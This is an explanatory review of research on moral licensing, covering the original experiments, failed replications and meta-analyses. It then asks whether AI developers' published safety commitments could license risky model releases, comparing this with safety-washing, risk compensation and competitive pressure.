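# Moral licensing and AI safety commitments

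## What moral licensing is and where the idea came from

Moral licensing is the hypothesis in social psychology that doing something good makes people more willing to do something questionable afterwards. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) brought it to prominence with three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. Psychologists have since looked for it in charitable giving, shopping, volunteering and cheating. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's safety commitments (its public promises about how it will limit danger from its models) might make a later risky release more likely. No known study has tested this inside an AI company, and the existing evidence concerns individuals, mostly in short experiments.

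Moral licensing means that a person who has done something good then behaves less well than an otherwise similar person who hasn't. Suppose a man gives blood in the morning, and in the afternoon he keeps an extra banknote that a cashier hands him by mistake. This doesn't show moral licensing, because he might have kept the banknote anyway. To test for it, an experimenter would randomly assign people to give blood or do something morally neutral, then compare how many in each group keep the banknote. If clearly more of the donors keep it, giving blood probably made the difference.

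The choice of comparison group for the donors also matters. *Moral Self-Licensing*, a review of the early literature by Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), describes an experiment in which people who recalled a moral action cheated more on a maths task than people who recalled an immoral one. This difference could reflect licensing, but it would also appear if remembering a good deed had no effect and remembering a bad one shamed people into honesty. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, by Mullen and Monin (2016), criticizes many studies for having no baseline group, which made it impossible to tell whether licensing had occurred. Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024) includes "a neutral baseline condition" in the definition it gives when explaining how a replication project chose its experiments.

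Psychologists express the gap between two such groups as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages measured in standard deviations. It is written d, or g when it includes a correction for small samples. At 0.2 the groups overlap almost entirely, while at 0.8 nearly four-fifths of one group score above the other group's average.

### Monin and Miller's experiments

Someone who thinks a man would do better in a particular job may not say so, for fear of looking sexist or of being sexist. Monin and Miller suspected that people speak more freely once they have given themselves some proof that they aren't sexist.

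In Study 1, an experimenter asked students on campus to fill in an anonymous two-page survey, and the analysis covers 200 of them. One group of 60 marked five statements about "most women" as right or wrong, such as that most women are not really smart. Another 59 judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject outright. The remaining 81 saw no statements. All 200 students then imagined running a small cement company that needs someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen, and rated whether the job suited one sex better. They used a seven-point scale on which 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant it suited a man better.

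The change of wording worked as intended, with students rejecting an average of 4.15 of the five "most" statements but only 2.49 of the "some" statements. Men who had judged the "most" version then averaged 5.1 on the cement job, against 4.4 for men who had judged the "some" version and 4.6 for men who had seen no statements. Women's averages barely differed (4.4, 4.3 and 4.4). Monin and Miller had not predicted this difference between men and women. They suggested that the statements had insulted the women instead of reassuring them. Some women did complain about the statements, but this explanation is a guess made after seeing the data. Monin and Miller had stronger evidence against another explanation, that merely reading crudely sexist statements had made the men's answers more sexist. When another 39 men rated how ambiguous the same statements were, without accepting or rejecting any,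 the effect did not appear.

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, put the original effect at d = 0.87, which is large for social psychology. That is close to the difference in Study 1 between men who saw the "most" wording and men who saw the "some" wording. But the definition requires a neutral comparison, and the difference between men who saw the "most" wording and men who saw no statements is about 0.6. Including the women would make it smaller still.

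Study 2 changed the good deed, partly to avoid offending half the participants. Its 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a starting job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, with a prestigious university, an economics major and the highest grades. In the sexism half of the study, the photograph showed this applicant as either a White woman or a White man, and the students then answered the cement question. In the racism half, the best applicant was either a Black man or a White man, and the students then imagined being police chief in a small rural town where officers tell racist jokes and a Black patrolman has quit within a year. They had to say whether a vacancy suited one ethnicity better. In both scenarios, students could give a respectable reason for a preference that might also come from prejudice.

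Students whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man, or a White officer, than the control group did (4.8 against 4.4). This time women showed the effect as much as men. About 17 percent of the students had not chosen the star applicant, and when Monin and Miller excluded them, the gap widened slightly, to 4.9 against 4.3.

The students had done very little to earn this freedom, since picking the best applicant is ordinary self-interest. Monin and Miller compared the result to tokenism, where an organisation advertises its few minority employees as proof of its fairness. They also considered whether students were only balancing their choices by picking a woman for one job and a man for the next. If so, the control students, who had all just chosen a White man, should then have favoured a woman or a Black officer, but they did not.

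Neither experiment showed whether the first choice protected students' reputation with the experimenter or their own self-image. The surveys were anonymous, but the same experimenter collected both answers, so students might have felt safe only because that person had already seen the choice that made them look unprejudiced. Study 3 was designed to separate the two explanations. If licensing works through reputation, it should disappear when the person reading the second answer doesn't know the first, but if it works through self-image, it should remain. So in one group, a second experimenter handed out the police scenario after the consulting task and presented it as separate research. These students averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 for students who gave both answers to one experimenter and 4.2 for students without credentials.

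Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by affecting how people see themselves. The group means fit that reading, but the experiment had 30 students in three groups and, judging by the paper's statistics, only nine of them met the second experimenter. The results can suggest that the effect persists when the audience changes, but nine students are too few to show that the audience is irrelevant, because a substantial difference could easily go undetected. The students also still had an audience, since a stranger was going to read their second answer. The better evidence for the basic effect is a follow-up that Monin and Miller report in their discussion, in which 191 students went through the racism version of Study 2. The credentials effect appeared again, and it was about as strong in students who wanted for their own sake to be unprejudiced as in students who mainly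 worried about what others thought.

### Credits and credentials

Monin and Miller called what their students had acquired "moral credentials", meaning a good record that makes a later doubtful act look innocent, to oneself or to others. On this account, the student who favours a White officer takes the earlier choice as evidence that the preference is not racist, rather than as permission for a little racism.

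An older account, which Merritt and colleagues trace to work by the psychologist Nisan around 1990, explains licensing through moral credits. Good deeds build up a balance, as in a bank account, and bad deeds draw it down. In this account, the person knows that the act is wrong but feels entitled to do it anyway.

An executive might work for years to recruit minority staff and then sexually harass a colleague. The credentials account predicts no licence in this case, because the recruiting record cannot make the harassment look innocent. The credits account does predict one, because good deeds in one domain can offset bad deeds in another. In *Letting people off the hook*, Effron and Monin (2010) presented participants with cases of this kind and found evidence of both processes. A good record led participants to judge blatant wrongdoing in a different domain less harshly, though they still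 recognised it as wrong. It also softened their judgement of ambiguous conduct in the same domain, such as promoting five White employees over two Black ones on stated grounds of competence, by changing how they interpreted that conduct. The record did not help when the wrongdoing was blatant and in the same domain, because the executive then looked like a hypocrite. However, these participants were judging someone else, which gives only indirect evidence of what people permit themselves.

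Merritt and colleagues describe another difference between credits and credentials, which matters for predicting conduct over years. Credits get used up, so a person who uses them should feel worse afterwards and have fewer left for next time. Credentials can cover any number of later acts, as long as each can be interpreted innocently. They thought both processes were probably real and operated in different situations, but conceded that most of the experiments then available fitted either one.

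### The opposite pattern

Much older research suggests the opposite effect. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to accept a large, ugly billboard reading "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed, according to a social psychology textbook from W. W. Norton. Someone had visited other householders a few weeks earlier and asked them to display a sign three inches square. In that group 76 percent accepted the billboard, according to O'Reilly's *COMMITMENT*, an extract from a popular book on persuasion.

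In the foot-in-the-door effect, a small initial request makes people more likely to grant a larger one. The effect is the best-known source of evidence for moral consistency, the pattern in which one good act makes further good acts more likely. Some foot-in-the-door experiments have no moral content. One used a telephone survey about household products, followed by a request to let five men inspect the house. Ferguson and colleagues pooled the experiments in which the requests were for help, volunteering or donations, and found a shift of g = 0.44 towards consistency.

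The usual explanation is that people learn what they are like by watching what they do. A householder who has put up the little sign concludes that she supports this sort of thing, so she agrees to the next request. Monin and Miller saw that this posed a difficulty, since their own explanation also begins with a past act that strengthens a flattering self-image. They resolved it by asking which act changes the meaning of the other. Refusing the billboard would make the small sign look insincere, so the householder feels bound to accept. Favouring a man for the cement job does not undo an earlier rejection of sexism, which instead makes the preference look harmless. The effect of the first act should therefore depend on how ambiguous the second one is. If the second question had been more plainly about prejudice, Monin and Miller expected the first answer to constrain the students instead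 of freeing them.

Merritt and colleagues added that moral licensing may depend on whether people see the good act as a sign of commitment or as progress already made. A student who sees a day's work as proof of caring about an exam studies more, while one who sees it as progress goes out for the evening. They cite an experiment in which Democratic voters endorsed either Barack Obama or John Kerry, then divided money between an organisation serving a White community and one serving a Black community. Voters who scored higher on a measure of prejudice gave more to the organisation serving the White community after endorsing Obama than after endorsing Kerry. Those who scored lower gave it slightly less.

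All this is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Mullen and Monin found that people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how an act connects with their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. But they found almost no study in which both effects were statistically significant, so most of the experiments behind this rule support only half of it. Ferguson and colleagues point to a writing task in which people describe themselves with words for moral traits. It made participants less generous in one team's study and more helpful in another's.

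### The idea on LessWrong

An early discussion on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality that also became a main venue for debate about AI risk, is a 2009 post by Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain: *Doing your good deed for the day*. The post does not mention Monin and Miller. It rests on a study then awaiting publication, Mazar and Zhong (2010), *Do green products make us better people?*

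Mazar and Zhong showed participants an online shop stocked with either environmentally friendly or conventional products. In the first experiment, participants only rated the products and then played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another. Those who had seen the green products shared more. In the second, participants chose $25 worth of goods, with a one in twenty-five chance of receiving them, before playing the game, and the green shoppers shared less. In the third, participants shopped and then earned money by reporting what they saw in patterns of dots, under rules that let them earn more by lying. The green shoppers lied more, and they also took more money than they had won. Participants were assigned to the shops at random, so, as Yvain pointed out, the study does not show that environmentalists are bad people.

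Yvain drew a much broader conclusion from this. If part of the point of behaving well is to convince yourself that you are good, then anything that convinces you with little effort does damage, because it uses up "an exhaustible supply of moral fiber". In the post, Yvain compared this to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's idea of willpower as a limited resource. Yvain suspected that the harmful activities included joining a Facebook group against world hunger, reading a moving book about the poor and telling people how moving it was, "raising awareness" without offering a practical solution, and a good deal of political and philosophical argument. Yvain's remedy had been to count only giving money to organisations as a good deed. Yvain called this "a bit extreme" and admitted that it had stopped working after a return to school and the loss of an income. Yvain also asked people to give less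 moral acclaim for slightly moral acts.

This is the credits account under another name, and the shopping study only partly supports it. An effect of green shopping on honesty about dots fits credits better than credentials, because the two behaviours are unrelated. But Mazar and Zhong measured behaviour once, shortly after the purchase. They did not measure a stock of anything, or show that it was lower the next day. They also did not test the remedy, and if good deeds license bad ones, it is hard to see why a donation, the one deed still counted, should be exempt.

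Several commenters noticed the gap. One cited the foot-in-the-door experiments and suggested that timing might reconcile the findings, because the good feeling from a good deed fades quickly while the change in self-image lasts. Symbolic good deeds might then be useful practice rather than a drain. Another replied that the green shoppers had misbehaved in an unrelated setting, where a green self-image would not constrain them. The first responded with a study in which second-graders who had resisted an attractive toy after a mild request described themselves as more honest than other children did, and cheated less at a game a couple of weeks later. A third commenter thought the consistency point "significantly undermines" the post.

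Others wanted better data. One proposed running two charity drives, one selling cakes and the other durable bracelets, and testing the buyers' altruism an hour later and again after a week. Another wanted the research "reproduced thoroughly before drawing any conclusions". A later team repeated the green-shopping experiment and did not find the extra cheating.

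## Whether the effect replicates

Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) repeated the green-shopping experiment in both a very close copy and a looser version, and neither showed extra cheating. Their combined sample was 1,274 people, compared with 81 in Mazar and Zhong's cheating experiment, according to Kuper and Bott's *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019). *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports a preregistered replication, in which the researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data. That replication also did not find that one environmentally friendly act makes people less inclined to do another.

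### Direct replications

A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, usually with many more people. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) chose to replicate an influential paper by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009). In the original experiments, people who wrote a story about themselves using words for good traits then pledged less to charity, or cooperated less, than those who used neutral words. The original effects were around d = 0.6, but each group had only 14 to 17 people, so the true effect could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to above 1.3.

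In the first attempt, 105 Dutch students completed a translation of the original questionnaire and could then pledge money to a cause of their choice. In the second, 150 students imagined running a factory and decided how much of the time to operate costly pollution filters. The third asked 940 Americans both questions online. None of the three found that writing about good traits made people behave worse than writing with neutral words. Pooling them with the two original experiments gave an effect of d = 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

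In the online attempt, people who wrote about their bad traits pledged more than the other two groups. Without the neutral group, this difference could have looked like licensing. The replications also had a weakness, because about half the participants did not write about their own traits as instructed. Excluding them did not produce a licensing effect either.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) is the replication that supporters of licensing can most fairly cite. It repeated Monin and Miller's Study 1, which used statements about "most women" or "some women", in 20 North American student pools and one online sample. The 3,134 participants showed a licensing effect of d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original study. A randomly chosen licensed person would give a more biased answer than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 73 percent of the time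 at d = 0.87 and 54 percent at d = 0.15. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

That comparison exaggerates the drop, because the 0.87 covers only the men, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Licensing via Credentials*. Ebersole and colleagues' figure for the original effect in both sexes together converts to a d of about 0.4, and the replication found roughly a third of that.

Ebersole and colleagues had planned to test the original difference between men and women, which did not appear at all (p = 0.985). They added the successful test, of the overall effect, after seeing the results, because they wanted more effects to track across the academic semester. In a sample this large, the overall effect is very unlikely to be a fluke, but like the 0.87, it lacks a neutral comparison.

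Xiao and colleagues repeated Study 2, in which participants gained moral credentials by choosing a woman or a Black man for one job. They analysed 932 Americans recruited online, about a third of whom were in two groups that the original study did not have. In the police scenario, people offered a Black star applicant favoured a White officer about as much as the control group did (d = 0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom the analysis excludes). In the cement scenario, people offered a female star applicant favoured a man for the job less than the control group did (d = −0.38 to −0.50), which is moral consistency, the opposite of licensing.

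One of the added groups helps interpret this reversal. People who saw a Black star applicant and then answered the cement question gave almost the same average answer as the control group, 1.09 against 1.10 on a scale where 0 meant no preference and 3 a strong preference for a man. Those who had seen a female star applicant averaged 0.73. Something about considering a woman for the first job seems to have made people more careful about sexism when they considered the second.

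Ethan Meyers, who reviewed the plan for this replication, thought the original experiment was not worth repeating. In the reviews that accompany Chambers (2023), *Revisiting moral licensing*, Meyers argued that hiring the best candidate, who happens to be Black, is not an act against racism, and that someone who values merit could feel equally virtuous after hiring the best White man. The second answer, that a job suits men better, is not clearly wrong either, because a person can believe this is true on average and still hire a woman. In a later round of review, Meyers added that the original never tested whether credentials change how people interpret a doubtful act, which is how they are supposed to work.

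Xiao and colleagues did not fully agree, but they added questions asking participants how prejudiced each choice seemed. Meyers welcomed the questions and dropped the claim that licensing needs a clearly moral first act. If the original objection is right, the 2001 result would no longer support moral credentials, and the failure to replicate it would be only weak evidence against them.

### Pooled results and publication bias

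In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined the results of 91 studies with 7,397 participants, or about 81 per study, and found an average effect of d = 0.31. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a true effect of 0.31 only about three times in ten. Most studies that were run and reported honestly should therefore have failed to detect the effect, even if licensing is real.

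If journals mainly publish the tests that succeed, the average published effect will be too large. Blanken and colleagues found a sign of this publication bias, as published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Another sign is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance.

Kuper and Bott looked for this pattern in a later meta-analysis by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), which had found d = 0.32. The meta-analysis had included one effect of about 0.5, from the green-shopping paper, twice, and had recorded it as more than 3 both times. Correcting such errors and removing duplicates left 76 effects, with an average d of 0.27. Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias using two methods, which gave different results.

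PET-PEESE fits a line through the studies from the least to the most precise and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.05, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.16. The other method, a selection model, estimates how often non-significant results go unpublished and adjusts the average to match. It gave 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. PET-PEESE can overcorrect, for instance if researchers expected certain effects to be small and recruited more people to study them. The selection model's estimate depends on which results one assumes are easier to publish. When Kuper and Bott assumed in an unplanned analysis that nearly significant results are also easier to publish, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They concluded that the average effect is very small and could not rule out that it is zero.

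Ferguson and colleagues point out that the 2015 and 2017 meta-analyses also left out relevant studies. Both included experiments only if the researchers had predicted licensing, so they excluded experiments with the same kind of good deed if the researchers had predicted consistency. Their own analysis included both kinds, covering 217 effects from 31,242 people. It found reliable licensing only when the second act was negative, such as cheating (g = 0.25). When the second act was positive, such as giving to charity, a good deed did not reliably make people do less of it. Ferguson and colleagues could not readily explain this with any existing theory.

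Correcting an average cannot replace rerunning the experiments, which Donnelly and colleagues did on a larger scale. Twenty-two students on a doctoral course each repeated one experiment, drawn at random from 53 papers on licensing, with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Licensing appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but in 8 percent of the 25 replication findings. Another 20 percent of the replication findings showed consistency, and 72 percent showed neither.

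Two of the 25 findings (8%) showed licensing, and one of those was only marginally significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25, so this is hardly evidence of licensing. The five consistency results, which came from experiments on environmental behaviour and charitable giving, are harder to attribute to chance. Sixteen of the 25 findings pointed the same way as the original, but if either direction were equally likely, at least 16 would do so about one time in nine.

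Donnelly presented the audit in slides in 2024, and no journal version is known, so its details have had less scrutiny than those of the other replications. It also covered only experiments that could run online, which matters because of the most serious defence of licensing so far.

### Whether someone is watching

In 2020, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay failed to replicate an experiment by Conway and Peetz on recalling good and bad deeds. People who recalled a good deed gave more to charity than people who recalled something neutral. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* that licensing depends on reputation. Someone who has just impressed an observer can behave slightly worse and still look good, but a good deed that nobody sees doesn't build the reputation that makes this possible. Psychologists may therefore have removed what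 produced the effect when they moved their experiments online.

To test this, Rotella and colleagues gathered 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders rated how much participants in each experiment were observed. "Explicit" observation meant someone watched them or they knew someone would see their answers. "Some" meant other people were present, for example in a classroom, but didn't look at their answers. The table gives the average effect in each group, before and after correction for publication bias. The last column is a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Values below 1 favour no effect.

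| Observation | Effect before correction (g) | Effect after correction (g) | Interval after correction | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Some | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Explicit | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.00 to 0.79 | 9.14 |

The figures for unobserved participants come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives an effect of −0.01 and a Bayes factor of 0.11. Both sections put the effect at about zero, but the abstract's Bayes factor favours no effect by about nine to one, and the results section's by less than three to one.

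An effect of 0.51 under explicit observation would be substantial. A licensed person would behave worse than a randomly chosen control about 64 percent of the time. But the estimate comes from 11 effects and 546 people, about 50 people per effect, and its interval extends down to zero. Publication bias distorts results most when studies are this small, and it is hard to correct for with only 11 effects. Rotella and colleagues reran the analysis under six other sets of starting assumptions. Five still favoured an effect and one slightly favoured no effect, with estimates between 0.22 and 0.47.

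Rotella and colleagues registered their prediction about observation in advance, which counts in its favour. But the 115 experiments weren't randomly assigned to have their participants observed or not, so those with observation may differ in other ways. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, but report that observation still predicted larger effects after they controlled for publication status and whether a study ran online.

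The lack of an observer explains some of the failed replications better than others. It could explain the audit's result, since the audit ran entirely online. It does not explain the first two attempts in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, which took place in a laboratory, as the original experiments had. The students sat at separate desks or in cubicles, so they were not closely watched. Still, those in the first attempt expected the experimenter to email them to confirm their pledge, and the only known difference in setting from the originals was that the laboratory was Dutch.

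*Many Labs 3* allows a more direct check because it ran the same experiment online and in student pools. In their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185*, Xiao and colleagues report effects of d = 0.17 online and 0.15 in the pools. If an audience matters, the pools should have shown more licensing. But the students also answered this part on a computer, so the comparison shows that going to a laboratory is not enough to strengthen the effect. It doesn't show what happens when someone reads the answers.

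The backwards result for gender is harder to explain this way. Taking away the observer should shrink licensing towards zero, but that doesn't explain why people who had just considered a female applicant would become less willing to favour a man. Xiao and colleagues also measured how much participants generally cared about their reputation. People who care more should have more to gain from credentials, but the data did not show this. Xiao and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because a personality trait is different from being watched and they had too few participants to test the point properly.

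A large experiment that randomly assigns participants to be observed or unobserved could settle the question. Xiao and colleagues called for a well-powered in-person study to compare with an online one, but no such test is known. Until someone runs it, licensing in front of an audience is the best-supported version of the effect and the most relevant to public pledges.

### Conditions for licensing or consistency

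Donnelly's slides list several other conditions that researchers have proposed might determine whether a good deed licenses a bad one or leads to another good one. Gneezy and colleagues (2012) found licensing after good acts that cost nothing and consistency after costly ones, possibly because giving something up better convinces people that they care. Susewind and Hoelzl (2014) found support for Merritt and colleagues' distinction between progress and commitment. Conway and Peetz (2012) found that recent good deeds license bad ones while older ones encourage more good deeds, much as one of Yvain's commenters had guessed.

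These ideas are reasonable, but they rest on single experiments from a literature whose main effect often fails to replicate. Conditions are also harder to test than the effect itself, because showing that it appears in one situation and vanishes in another takes about four times as many people. Rotella and Barclay's replication, in which recalling a good deed increased giving, counts against part of Conway and Peetz's work.

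The pooled data give these proposals little support. Blanken and colleagues found no support for any of the conditions they could test. Rotella and colleagues expected more licensing when the second act was morally ambiguous, as Monin and Miller's account implies, but found no difference. This is a weak test, because their coders may have judged ambiguity differently from the participants, but it still had a fair chance of detecting the predicted effect. Whether the two acts belonged to the same domain also made no difference.

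### Good deeds in everyday life

All of this evidence comes from experiments, most of them short. Hofmann and colleagues (2014) instead followed more than 1,000 people in daily life. Five times a day, at random moments, a message asked whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a good or bad deed in the past hour. People who reported doing a good deed were about 5 percent less likely to report doing another one later. Ferguson and colleagues count this study among the evidence for licensing.

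Licensing is one explanation. Another is that many good deeds are planned. Someone who volunteers on Saturday morning may have no other good deeds planned that day, and so would report fewer later without feeling entitled to behave worse. A general decline in behaviour over the day probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because witnessing a good or bad deed did not predict worse behaviour later. But the good deeds were not randomly assigned, so the data cannot separate planning from licensing. Even if licensing explains the whole drop, one good deed makes another only about a twentieth less likely, so it keeps most of its value. Receiving a good deed had a larger effect, and it made people more likely to do one themselves.

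## How licensing differs from safety-washing and other explanations

Suppose an AI company publishes a safety policy that promises eight weeks of testing for every new model. Six months later, it releases a model after two weeks of testing. The policy may have licensed the release, but at least three other explanations fit these two events.

If licensing is the explanation, the policy was sincere. Publishing it made the executives feel they had shown that they were responsible, so when the deadline came they were more willing to cut testing short. On the credits account, they knew two weeks was too little but felt they had earned an exception. On the credentials account, two weeks seemed to them a reasonable decision by a careful company. Without the policy, they would have tested for longer, say four weeks.

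If the policy is safety-washing, the people who wrote it never expected to keep its promise once doing so became expensive. They wrote it to reassure regulators, customers and recruits. The model would have had two weeks of testing even without it. The policy might still have done harm by keeping critics quiet, but it did not weaken anyone's restraint inside the company.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes the activity seem less dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman popularized the idea in 1975 when he argued that drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. In the example, the executives believe that the policy's other measures, such as better security and a procedure for withdrawing a faulty model, have made a release less dangerous, so two weeks of testing seems enough. As with licensing, they would have tested for longer without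 the policy. But they might be right, because if the other measures work well, the total danger could fall despite the shorter testing.

Competition can explain short testing without moral licensing. In this explanation, the people who wrote the policy were sincere, but a rival announced a similar model and the executives feared losing customers. Without the policy, they would have tested for two weeks or less.

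| Explanation | Testing without the policy | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Longer | Executives cut testing after taking credit for the policy, although they think the model is as dangerous as before |
| Safety-washing | The same | Messages from when they wrote the policy show that nobody planned to pay for the testing |
| Risk compensation | Longer | Executives' estimates of the danger fell after the policy, and they test more when they learn that a safeguard doesn't work |
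| Competition | The same or shorter | Companies without a policy cut their testing just as much when a rival releases a model |

Most of this evidence is inside the company. Outsiders could compare companies with and without policies, but companies choose whether to publish one, and those building the most dangerous models may have the most reason to. Several explanations can also be true at once, because the people who write a policy may be sincere while the executive who approves it is not.

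Licensing through credentials is especially hard to tell from risk compensation, since both make limited testing look acceptable. An unrelated good deed could help separate risk compensation from licensing through credits. For example, a large donation to a hospital might make executives feel entitled to cut corners, but it can't make a model seem less dangerous. Licensing theory is still better at explaining a lapse afterwards than at predicting one. The psychologist Daniel Effron similarly cautions in Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad* that the theory cannot predict whether a particular good act will lead to bad behaviour.

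### The history of "safety-washing"

The word "safetywashing" spread through a short LessWrong post, *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022). Scholl proposed it by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. Scholl argued that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to overstate how much their projects helped it, and that naming this practice would make it easier to notice and so avoid. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted knowing only what the company had published about its plans on its website.

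The most popular reply came from the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who recommended that authors who claim their paper reduces catastrophic risk from AI fill out a questionnaire explaining how. Another commenter expected the questionnaire to make the problem worse, because almost any AI paper can be connected to safety by some argument and researchers would be encouraged to supply one. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that safety-washing is harder to check than greenwashing. Anyone can compare a company's environmental claims with its carbon emissions, but there is no similar figure for AI safety because people don't agree on the right approach to it.

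Hendrycks later tried to measure part of the problem with Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). *Safetywashing* tested whether benchmarks sold as tests of safety mostly measure a model's general capability. They started with many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these usually do well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of the differences between them. They calculated this capabilities score for each model and checked how closely it correlated with scores on each safety benchmark. If the correlation is 0.9, for example, differences in general capability account for about four-fifths of the differences in safety scores, and a developer could improve its safety score simply by training a larger model.

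"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the amount of compute used in training. Those benchmarks can still be useful, because if more capable models really do make fewer dangerous mistakes, a safety benchmark should register it. But a developer whose score rises only because its model is more capable shouldn't get credit for safety work it hasn't done.

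"Safety-washing" now has several meanings. Scholl used it for people misrepresenting their projects, while Ren and colleagues used it for capabilities progress that passes for safety progress, which can happen without any intention to mislead. Some LessWrong users have since applied it to sincere research that an employer's incentives have distorted. Safety-washing in that sense comes close to licensing, because the researchers deceive themselves as well. But in licensing the good deed causes the later lapse, whereas distorted research could mislead people even if no one's conduct changed.

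### Seeking credentials before a doubtful act

Some people do good because they expect to do something that will look bad. In a study that Merritt and colleagues describe in their 2010 review, participants saw a White and a Black job applicant and knew they would have to choose between them 24 hours later. Before choosing, they judged whether five ambiguous acts were racist, such as a police officer stopping a Black man who matched a suspect's description. Participants saw more racism in the acts when the White applicant was better qualified and they could therefore expect to reject the Black one.

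*The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies in which participants tried to establish that they were not racist before doing something they expected might suggest otherwise. In two of the studies they expected to turn down a Black candidate, and in the third they expected to take a test that might reveal unconscious racial bias.

Looking for moral credentials lies between licensing and safety-washing. The good act is partly for show, as in safety-washing, but the person may sincerely believe in it and may want the reassurance as much as the audience does. The studies show that people look for credentials, but not that the credentials change what they do next. Someone who plans to hire the better-qualified White applicant would probably do so without credentials, and there may be nothing wrong with that choice.

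If the AI company's executives had already planned a rushed release when they commissioned the safety policy, the policy can't have given them the idea. But they might have backed out of the release without it.

### Whether an organisation can have a licence

Moral licensing in a company has to work through its people, because the company itself has no self-image to protect. The simplest case is an executive who signs a safety policy and later approves a risky release. In a large company, different people often make these two decisions, so licensing would require one person's good deed to affect another's behaviour.

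Five studies in Kouchaki's *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011) suggest that people become more willing to express prejudice after learning that members of their own group behaved without prejudice. In one study, participants judged a Hispanic applicant more harshly if they identified strongly with the group that had behaved well. In another, Kouchaki manipulated how strongly participants identified with the group, which is better evidence that identification matters than measuring it would be. Participants who had seen a group member make an unprejudiced hiring decision were more likely to reject a Black man for a job stereotypically suited to the majority.

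If the same happens in companies, engineers who are proud of their employer's safety team might take less care over their own tests, and the proudest would be the most likely to do so. But Kouchaki's method closely resembles Monin and Miller's hiring experiment, which Xiao and colleagues failed to replicate with a much larger sample. Licensing from someone else's good deed should, if anything, be harder to produce than licensing from one's own.

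A good record can also lead outsiders to excuse later conduct, although Effron and Monin found that within a single domain it excuses only ambiguous conduct. A safety policy and a badly tested model belong to the same domain, so the policy should protect the company only while it is debatable whether the testing was adequate. Once two weeks of testing is plainly too short, having promised eight makes the company look hypocritical. Regulators and journalists could give a company this kind of licence even if its executives felt no freer, and the company could then release the model because it expected little criticism.

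Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, model mathematically how reputation could link public and private conduct. In their model, people care how they appear in both settings, and behaving well in public leads them to behave more selfishly in private. Making more behaviour public can reduce good conduct in both settings. According to a later version of the paper, the results of their laboratory experiment matched the predictions. A published policy is far more visible than the testing behind it, so the model would apply to the example if executives care about their image as individuals do. The model also fits the finding by Rotella and colleagues that licensing is strongest when someone is watching.

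### Companies' good works and their later conduct

Writers on business ethics often illustrate licensing with corporate scandals. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* is a conceptual review that deals with corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's voluntary efforts to benefit society. It discusses Enron, whose chief executive Kenneth Lay was a prominent philanthropist, and Volkswagen, which had published well-received reports on making its cars greener. But Volkswagen installed devices to cheat emissions tests, which is hard to do while sincerely believing in one's green reports, so the case looks at least as much like greenwashing as licensing.

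Comparing many companies avoids picking only memorable scandals. In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) predicted that leaders of socially responsible companies would later use up their moral credits by treating employees, customers or others badly. They found this pattern, and it was stronger at companies whose chief executives tried to project a moral image, according to Sean Nealon's announcement for the University of California, Riverside.

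The second finding fits both licensing and washing. A chief executive who cares mainly about appearing moral might well fund good works and mistreat employees without either causing the other. A company that expects trouble might also invest in good works beforehand, as Merritt and colleagues' participants did. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (Bouwman and Indriawan, 2025) cites an earlier study by Kotchen and Moon that found that responsible and irresponsible conduct went together but established no causal link.

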